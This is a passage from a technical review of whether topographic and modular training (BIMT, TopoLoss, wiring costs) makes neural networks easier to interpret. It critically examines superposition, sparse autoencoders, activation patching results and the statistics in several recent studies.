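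Predictions about what the visible parts do are less reliable. A reader of the modular addition drawing might expect the three groups to work independently or to back each other up, but the lesion results contradict both expectations. In the permutation network, a reader who counted the units might infer a textbook representation that the network does not have. In each case, researchers had to intervene in the network or analyse its activations to find out what the parts did. The drawing showed them where to look, which saves a good deal of work in a network with hundreds of units, but it did not show how the network performed the computation.

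Some tasks also have no independent parts to find. The product $x_1x_2$ can't be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, since the effect of changing one input depends on the other. A network could still compute it in two tidy branches:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

Both branches need both inputs, and neither branch means much alone. The drawing would correctly show how the network calculates the product, but a reader would be wrong to treat the branches as separate parts of the problem. Modular addition and permutations don't have independent parts either, yet the permutation network has the highest $Q$ in the table, so high modularity is not evidence that a task can be split into such parts.

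Liu and colleagues judged readability by looking at the drawings. A fairer test would give people drawings of BIMT and L1 networks and ask them to predict the effect of a lesion or a changed input. If people predicted no better with the BIMT drawings, the tidiness of those drawings would be mainly cosmetic.

### Attempts to go beyond small networks

All these networks are small enough to draw, and Liu and colleagues say drawing is useful only for small networks. They asked whether fine-tuning a large language model with BIMT could make it more interpretable. Swapping units is harder in transformers, because units in an attention layer can swap only within their own head, although whole heads can also swap. All layers that write to the residual stream must share one order. Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalisation, which worked in their two-layer model but might not in a deep one.

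Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that swapping also raised memory use during training by almost half and made training much longer, even for a small digit classifier. He warns that squeezing a network into few units could make each unit respond to several unrelated things, which would make a sparse drawing of the network harder to interpret than it looks.

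*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) builds directly on BIMT. It applies a distance-weighted penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and adds methods for extracting the modules and determining their functions without relying on the naked eye. Much larger networks would probably need such methods.

Work on language models has mostly pursued the same goal with other methods. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) cites BIMT but restricts how attention heads exchange information instead of penalising distance. In a model with 29 million weights, the recommended version raised validation loss by 2.5 per cent, and fully separate heads raised it by 8 per cent. *CORTEX* (2026) divides a language model's weights into shared and specialised modules according to how text from different fields affects them during training. Neither study tests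 BIMT itself at that scale.

Large models may also develop functional modules without a penalty that encourages them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on largely distinct sets of units, although training did not penalise activity. If so, a wiring cost in a large model would mainly place together units that are already specialised, as the spatial loss did in Topo-Omni.

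## Do interpretability tools work better on topographic networks?

Drawings of a network stop being useful once it has thousands of units, so researchers use tools that measure what the units respond to and how they affect the network's answer. A spatial layout could make these tools work better in three ways. Single units might have clearer meanings, the network might use fewer features to represent each input, or the units that matter for an answer might lie close together. A network could show any of these improvements without the others, so each needs its own test.

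### Superposition and the tools for studying it

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that networks do not naturally divide into meaningful parts at the level of single units, attention heads or layers. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a face.

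Suppose two units have to represent three features: faces, clocks and dogs. The network could give each feature a pair of activations, such as (1, 0) for a face, (−0.5, 0.87) for a clock and (−0.5, −0.87) for a dog. A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying the current activations by that feature's pair and adding the products. If the image shows only a clock, the clock scores 1 and the face and dog each score −0.5, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. If all three appear together, the activations cancel out and the method fails. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

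A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Neither unit in this example is monosemantic, since the second one's activation is positive for clocks and negative for dogs.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the features from the activations. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the autoencoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list with only a few nonzero entries, then reconstructs the original activations from that list. In the example, it would turn the two activations (−0.5, 0.87) into the three entries (0, 1, 0), so one feature is active. TopK autoencoders keep exactly $k$ entries for each input. Others have an L1 penalty on the entries, and its strength affects how many stay active. The number of active features is therefore partly the researcher's choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*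 (2026) also notes that the same activity can be decomposed into features in more than one way.

Activation patching tests how a group of units affects a network's answer. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of its activations, and copies them into a run on the Colosseum sentence. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark.

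Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. If the right answer requires both unit A and unit B, restoring A alone doesn't fix a wrong answer, but disrupting A alone makes a right answer wrong. If either unit is enough, restoring A alone fixes the wrong answer, and disrupting A alone leaves the right answer unchanged.

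### A test on small vision transformers

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested all three possible improvements. Their workshop study, which they describe as the first of its kind for TopoLoss, used nine vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 384 units. They trained them on about 127,000 photographs from ImageNet-100. Three networks had no spatial loss, three had a weak one and three had a strong one, and each group used the same three random seeds. The spatial loss was

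$$L_{\text{topo}} = \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

where $i$ and $j$ are adjacent units and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their weights in the output step of attention. Ranka and colleagues call this TopoLoss, but the loss that Deb and colleagues introduced under that name compares each map of weights with a blurred copy and ignores the overall size of the weights. The results may therefore not apply to TopoNets, which the paper also credits to the wrong researchers.

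For the patching test, they chose 20 classes and found the 16 units that each class activated most strongly. They copied these units' activations from an image of the class into a run on an image of another class, and measured how much the network's score changed. The patching ratio divides this change by the change from patching 16 random units.

| Measure (average) | No spatial loss | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ |
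|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Selectivity of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active autoencoder features | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Dimensions holding 95% of the variation | 167 | 158 | 142 |
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Distance between the 16 chosen units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |

From these results, Ranka and colleagues conclude that topographic training left single units as they were but concentrated causally important units into local structures.

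### Single units did not become clearer

The selectivity score measures how evenly a unit's activation is spread over the 100 classes:

$$M = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the spread, and $H_{\max}$ is its value when all classes activate the unit equally. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to ten classes scores 0.5. A score of 0.234 is equivalent to responding equally to about 34 of the 100 classes, and 0.236 to just under 34. The scores varied by only about 0.002 between seeds, so this null result is precise enough to rule out all but a small difference.

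Even at $\alpha = 1.0$, only 0.78 per cent of units (three in a layer of 384) scored above 0.5, compared with 0.26 per cent (one unit) without the spatial loss.

However, the score can miss some monosemantic units. A unit that detects only wheels would respond to cars, trucks and bicycles, so the score would count it as unselective. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that image classes may be too coarse for features such as textures and parts. The null result therefore applies only to class selectivity, and a spatial loss could still make units more specific in other ways.

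Other topographic networks give little reason to expect more specific units. The seRNNs were more modular than their controls, but their units were less specialised. Truong and Hasson found that units trained with a smoothness loss on weights were inactive for fewer images than control units. In the photograph networks, the loss also raised the entropy of each unit's activations at every strength. Truong and Hasson interpret this as greater sensitivity to the input. A unit that is active for more images can still represent one concept, such as how round an object is, but its activity is less sparse.

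### Fewer active features?

The number of active autoencoder features fell by 11 per cent at $\alpha = 1.0$. The share of dead features, which are almost never active, rose from 0.2 to 3.8 per cent. Ranka and colleagues treat both changes as signs of less superposition, although they call the evidence only suggestive because accuracy also fell.

The study reports averages above 1,100 active features per token, which does not fit the TopK autoencoder it describes, with 2,048 features and $k = 32$. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applies TopK autoencoders to similar networks, defines $k$ as the number of selected features. By that definition, no token could have more than 32 active features.

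An appendix describes a second autoencoder, with 1,536 features and an L1 penalty. Its counts were 1,304, 1,316 and 1,189 for the three loss strengths. These are close to the counts in the main results, so the main counts probably come from an autoencoder of this kind.

Such an autoencoder is hardly sparse. In the network without a spatial loss, about 85 per cent of the second autoencoder's features were active for a typical token, so it used more than 1,300 active features to describe 384 activations. The features had an average selectivity of only 0.021, which is what a feature would score if it responded equally to about 91 of the 100 classes. They were less selective than the original units, although a sparse autoencoder is meant to find features that are easier to interpret. A drop in the number of such features is therefore weak evidence about superposition.

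A simpler explanation for the drop is that smoothness reduces the number of independent ways in which activity varies, so an autoencoder has less to describe. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation fell by 15 per cent, slightly more than the number of active features did. Active features per dimension rose from 7.6 without the spatial loss to 8.0 at $\alpha = 1.0$. If these counts measure superposition at all, they suggest that the spatial loss slightly increased it.

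Accuracy is another possible explanation. Across the nine networks, differences in accuracy accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the number of active features. After adjusting for accuracy, two of the three networks with the strong loss had fewer active features than expected (by 54 and 37) and one had more (by 21). On average, the three had 23 fewer than expected, about a sixth of the original drop.

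This adjustment may remove too much, because the networks with the strong loss were also the least accurate, and a regression can't separate the two effects. A better comparison would use the networks without a spatial loss from earlier in training, when their accuracy was also 59.6 per cent. The autoencoders would also need to reconstruct the activations equally well, because a less accurate reconstruction usually needs fewer features.

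Results with the weak loss do not support a steady trend. Accuracy and the number of active features both rose slightly at $\alpha = 0.1$, although a figure caption in the paper says the number of active features falls steadily as $\alpha$ increases.

### Do the important units gather in one place?

The study's main positive result is that the patching ratio rose with the strength of the spatial loss. But Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by how strongly a class activated them, not by position. Even without a spatial loss, patching these units had 1.68 times the effect of patching random ones, so a ratio above 1 does not show that the chosen units form a cluster.

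To check whether they did, Ranka and colleagues measured the average distance between the chosen units on a 16 by 24 sheet. The chosen units were 9.95 steps apart on average at $\alpha = 1.0$, compared with 10.62 for random units. Sixteen units packed into a 4 by 4 block would average 2.14 steps apart, so the strong loss moved the average about 8 per cent of the way from a random arrangement to a compact patch.

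The average distance could miss clustering if each class has several patches. Two tight groups of eight units, 18 steps apart, would have an average distance of about 10.4, almost the same as for random units. Counting how many chosen units are next to another chosen unit would detect these groups. The paper also describes the training grid as square, although 384 units can't fill a square grid. If the training grid differed from the 16 by 24 sheet, the distances would be misleading.

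With the weak loss ($\alpha = 0.1$), the ratio rose from 1.68 to 2.27, more than half of the full increase, while the distance between the chosen units hardly changed ($p = 0.66$). By the study's own measure of distance, much of the patching effect therefore did not depend on bringing units closer together.

The ratio could have risen for other reasons. If each of 16 units moves a score by 0.1 and all of them push it the same way, the total change is 1.6. If they push in random directions, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.4. A smoothness loss makes some units more alike, so the units that respond most to a class may be more likely to push together. That would be a real effect of topographic training, but it would show redundancy between units, not a local circuit. The ratio would also rise if patching random units had less effect than before. The paper reports the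 effects of patching chosen and random units separately only for $\alpha = 1.0$, so we can't tell which of the two changed.

Units with large activations may also affect a network for reasons unrelated to the class. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that in studies where researchers switched off language-selective units, the damage could come from a few units with extreme activations, whose loss disrupts the network generally. A fairer control for the patching test would use random units whose activations change as much between the two images as those of the chosen units.

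The test also doesn't show that the chosen units are sufficient for recognising a class, although Ranka and colleagues claim it does. It measures how much the score changes, but not in which direction. Even a change in the right direction can be small. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10 on an image of a dog and 2 on an image of a car. If patching raises the score on the car image from 2 to 3, that increase is only an eighth of the difference between the two images, but it could still be three times the effect of patching random units.

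*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a fuller test on a small language model. For each of 16 prompts, it measured how well a group of 20 units alone reproduced the model's prediction and how much of the prediction remained without them. On average, the groups gave the predicted word about the same probability as the full model. Removing a group typically left 12 per cent of that probability, while removing 11 random units left almost all of it.

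### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Ranka and colleagues report $p < 0.0001$ for the rise in the patching ratio. This test treats the 60 combinations of 20 classes and three seeds as independent observations, but the 20 classes within a seed all come from the same network. If that network has an unusually high ratio by chance, many of its classes may have high ratios for the same reason.

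A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $m$ is the number per network and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations from the same network. With 60 observations, 20 per network, the sample is equivalent to about 21 independent observations if $\rho = 0.1$ and about six if $\rho = 0.5$. The result for the distance between units ($p = 0.0005$) has the same weakness.

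A test on the seed averages gives $p = 0.082$. With three pairs of networks, a difference has to be 4.3 times its standard error to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and this one was about 3.3 times. Ranka and colleagues rightly say that this test has too few seeds to be reliable. The consistent direction is also some evidence of an increase. The three networks with the strong loss had ratios of 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, compared with an average of 1.68 without the loss. An appendix gives different ratios from a test on a single class (3.77, 2.36 and 2.22), but these are also all above 1.68. The increase may well be real, but testing more classes can't make up for having so few networks.

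A smaller network did not show the same increase. Ranka and colleagues trained one transformer with four layers of 128 units at each loss strength. The patching ratio was 1.19 without a spatial loss, 1.42 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.12 at $\alpha = 1.0$. They had calculated that $\alpha = 0.38$ would put about as much pressure on this network as $\alpha = 1.0$ did on the larger one, but the ratio at 0.38 was only 1.11. They suggest that the effect may need a deeper network. With only one seed per setting, chance could also explain the pattern.

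The first half of the paper's title, that topographic training concentrates causal circuits, therefore goes beyond the evidence. Strongly activated units probably have more influence on the answer after topographic training, but the study provides only weak evidence that these units are close together. It also did not test how they connect to one another, which a claim about circuits would require.

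A direct test would choose units by position. Researchers could patch every 4 by 4 block on the sheet, measure its effect on each class, and look for blocks that strongly affect a few classes and have little or no effect on the others. They could repeat this on an ordinary network after sorting its units by similarity. If the sorted network had blocks that were just as selective, topographic training would be unnecessary for finding them.

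### Modules in networks that learn to navigate

The best evidence that researchers can intervene on whole groups of units comes from networks trained with a wiring cost. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle trained small networks to move through simple grid worlds. They penalised long connections and swapped units to shorten them, as in brain-inspired modular training. An algorithm then divided each network into modules, using the connections and correlations between units.

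The modules specialised in different directions of movement. The researchers disabled a module by setting all its weights to a large negative value. In one network, this reduced movements up and down by 95 per cent. In a three-dimensional world, disabling another module reduced movements forward and backward by 83 per cent. In worlds with moving obstacles, agents with disabled modules reached the goal less often, but the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules could apparently still choose safe moves.

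The separation was weaker in networks with a smaller wiring cost. In one of these, disabling the up–down module reduced up–down movements by 91 per cent, but disabling the left–right module reduced left–right movements by only 42 per cent.

To measure how separate a module is, Soligo and colleagues calculated its isolation:

$$I = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

$W_{\text{int}}$ is the total size of the weights inside the module, and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the total for those that cross its border. If the weights inside add up to 9 and those crossing the border add up to 1, the isolation is 0.9. A researcher can study a module with high isolation while tracking only a few signals from outside. Isolation rose with the wiring cost. However, in the task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules always used the input that identified the key,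 because the task can't be solved without it.

By the time separate modules first appeared, the agents' success had fallen by 11 to 13 per cent in the two obstacle worlds and by 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training also took 17 per cent longer. These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and the method found modules from connections and activity, not from a smooth map. The results are therefore evidence for sparse, local wiring, but don't show that a smoothness loss would have the same benefit.

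The layout also exposed a flaw in a network that played the video game Pong. The drawing showed strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The network was using this input because the opponent always followed the ball, so this strategy could have failed against a different opponent. When the researchers retrained the network without that input, its performance fell only slightly.

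### What a patch could offer

A map gives a researcher a short list of groups of units to examine. There are about $10^{28}$ ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 384, but only 273 ways to place a 4 by 4 block on a 16 by 24 sheet. If units with related functions lie together, a researcher could find important groups by testing those 273 blocks, without first knowing which concepts to look for. In All-TNNs, for instance, the orientation map helped to predict which areas would reduce the network's performance most if removed.

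Testing groups of units also makes sense when units can replace one another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models in which a backup component takes over when the usual one is disrupted, and cite a study in which the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Neighbours on a smooth sheet carry similar signals, so disrupting one unit may do little even if its function is essential. Disrupting the whole patch would also remove the nearby backups.

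Patches could also be useful for monitoring. If 16 neighbours carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has a quarter of the noise of a single unit. A monitor could follow a few dozen patch averages instead of hundreds of units. However, patch positions usually vary between networks, so researchers would have to identify the patches again after each training run.

### Why a layout may not help

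The distance between units matters much less in software than in a brain, because a researcher with access to an artificial network can read or change any 16 units as easily as 16 neighbouring ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that researchers can also switch off selective units in models without a spatial layout.

Researchers can also find candidate groups without a layout by looking for components that are active together. These groups need the same checks as a patch. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) grouped attention heads this way, then switched off each group and compared the effect with that of switching off matched random groups. In one language model, the grouping was much stronger than expected by chance, but switching off the group improved the model's predictions, so the group did not do the job that its shared activity suggested.

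Smoothness also doesn't separate meanings. Two neighbouring units that both respond strongly to faces and almost as strongly to clocks satisfy a smoothness loss perfectly, but a monitor that reads their average can't distinguish a face from a clock. A smooth map even needs units between its face patch and its place patch that respond to both. For example, the response to faces might fall from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 across five units while the response to places rises by the same steps. The middle three units are then less specific than they would be with a sharp border. Binhuraib and colleagues caution that contrasting types of sentence produced very similar patterns of average activity even where the Topoformer's smooth maps showed strong selectivity.

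Topography may also increase superposition. A smooth layer has fewer independent dimensions, so a network has to pack its features more tightly to represent the same number of them. It could instead represent fewer features, which would make it easier to describe but might reduce its accuracy.

Finally, a patch can still have many connections to the rest of the network. Units in the same layer of a transformer have no direct connections to one another, so if a patch lies within one layer, all its connections cross its border and its isolation is zero. Later layers can combine its signals with those of any other unit. A wiring cost can reduce the number of connections that cross the border, but a smoothness loss doesn't. Sheeran and colleagues call the connections of seRNNs readily interpretable, but they mean that distance and communicability help to explain where the strong connections are,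 not what those connections compute.

Researchers can narrow these interfaces without giving units positions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything a given task did not need. The remaining circuits often contained units that matched natural concepts, joined by a few easily interpreted connections. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' abilities, though using larger models eased this trade-off. But Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Because topographic training reduces accuracy, it would have to make circuits easier to understand than weight sparsity does at the same level of performance to be worthwhile.
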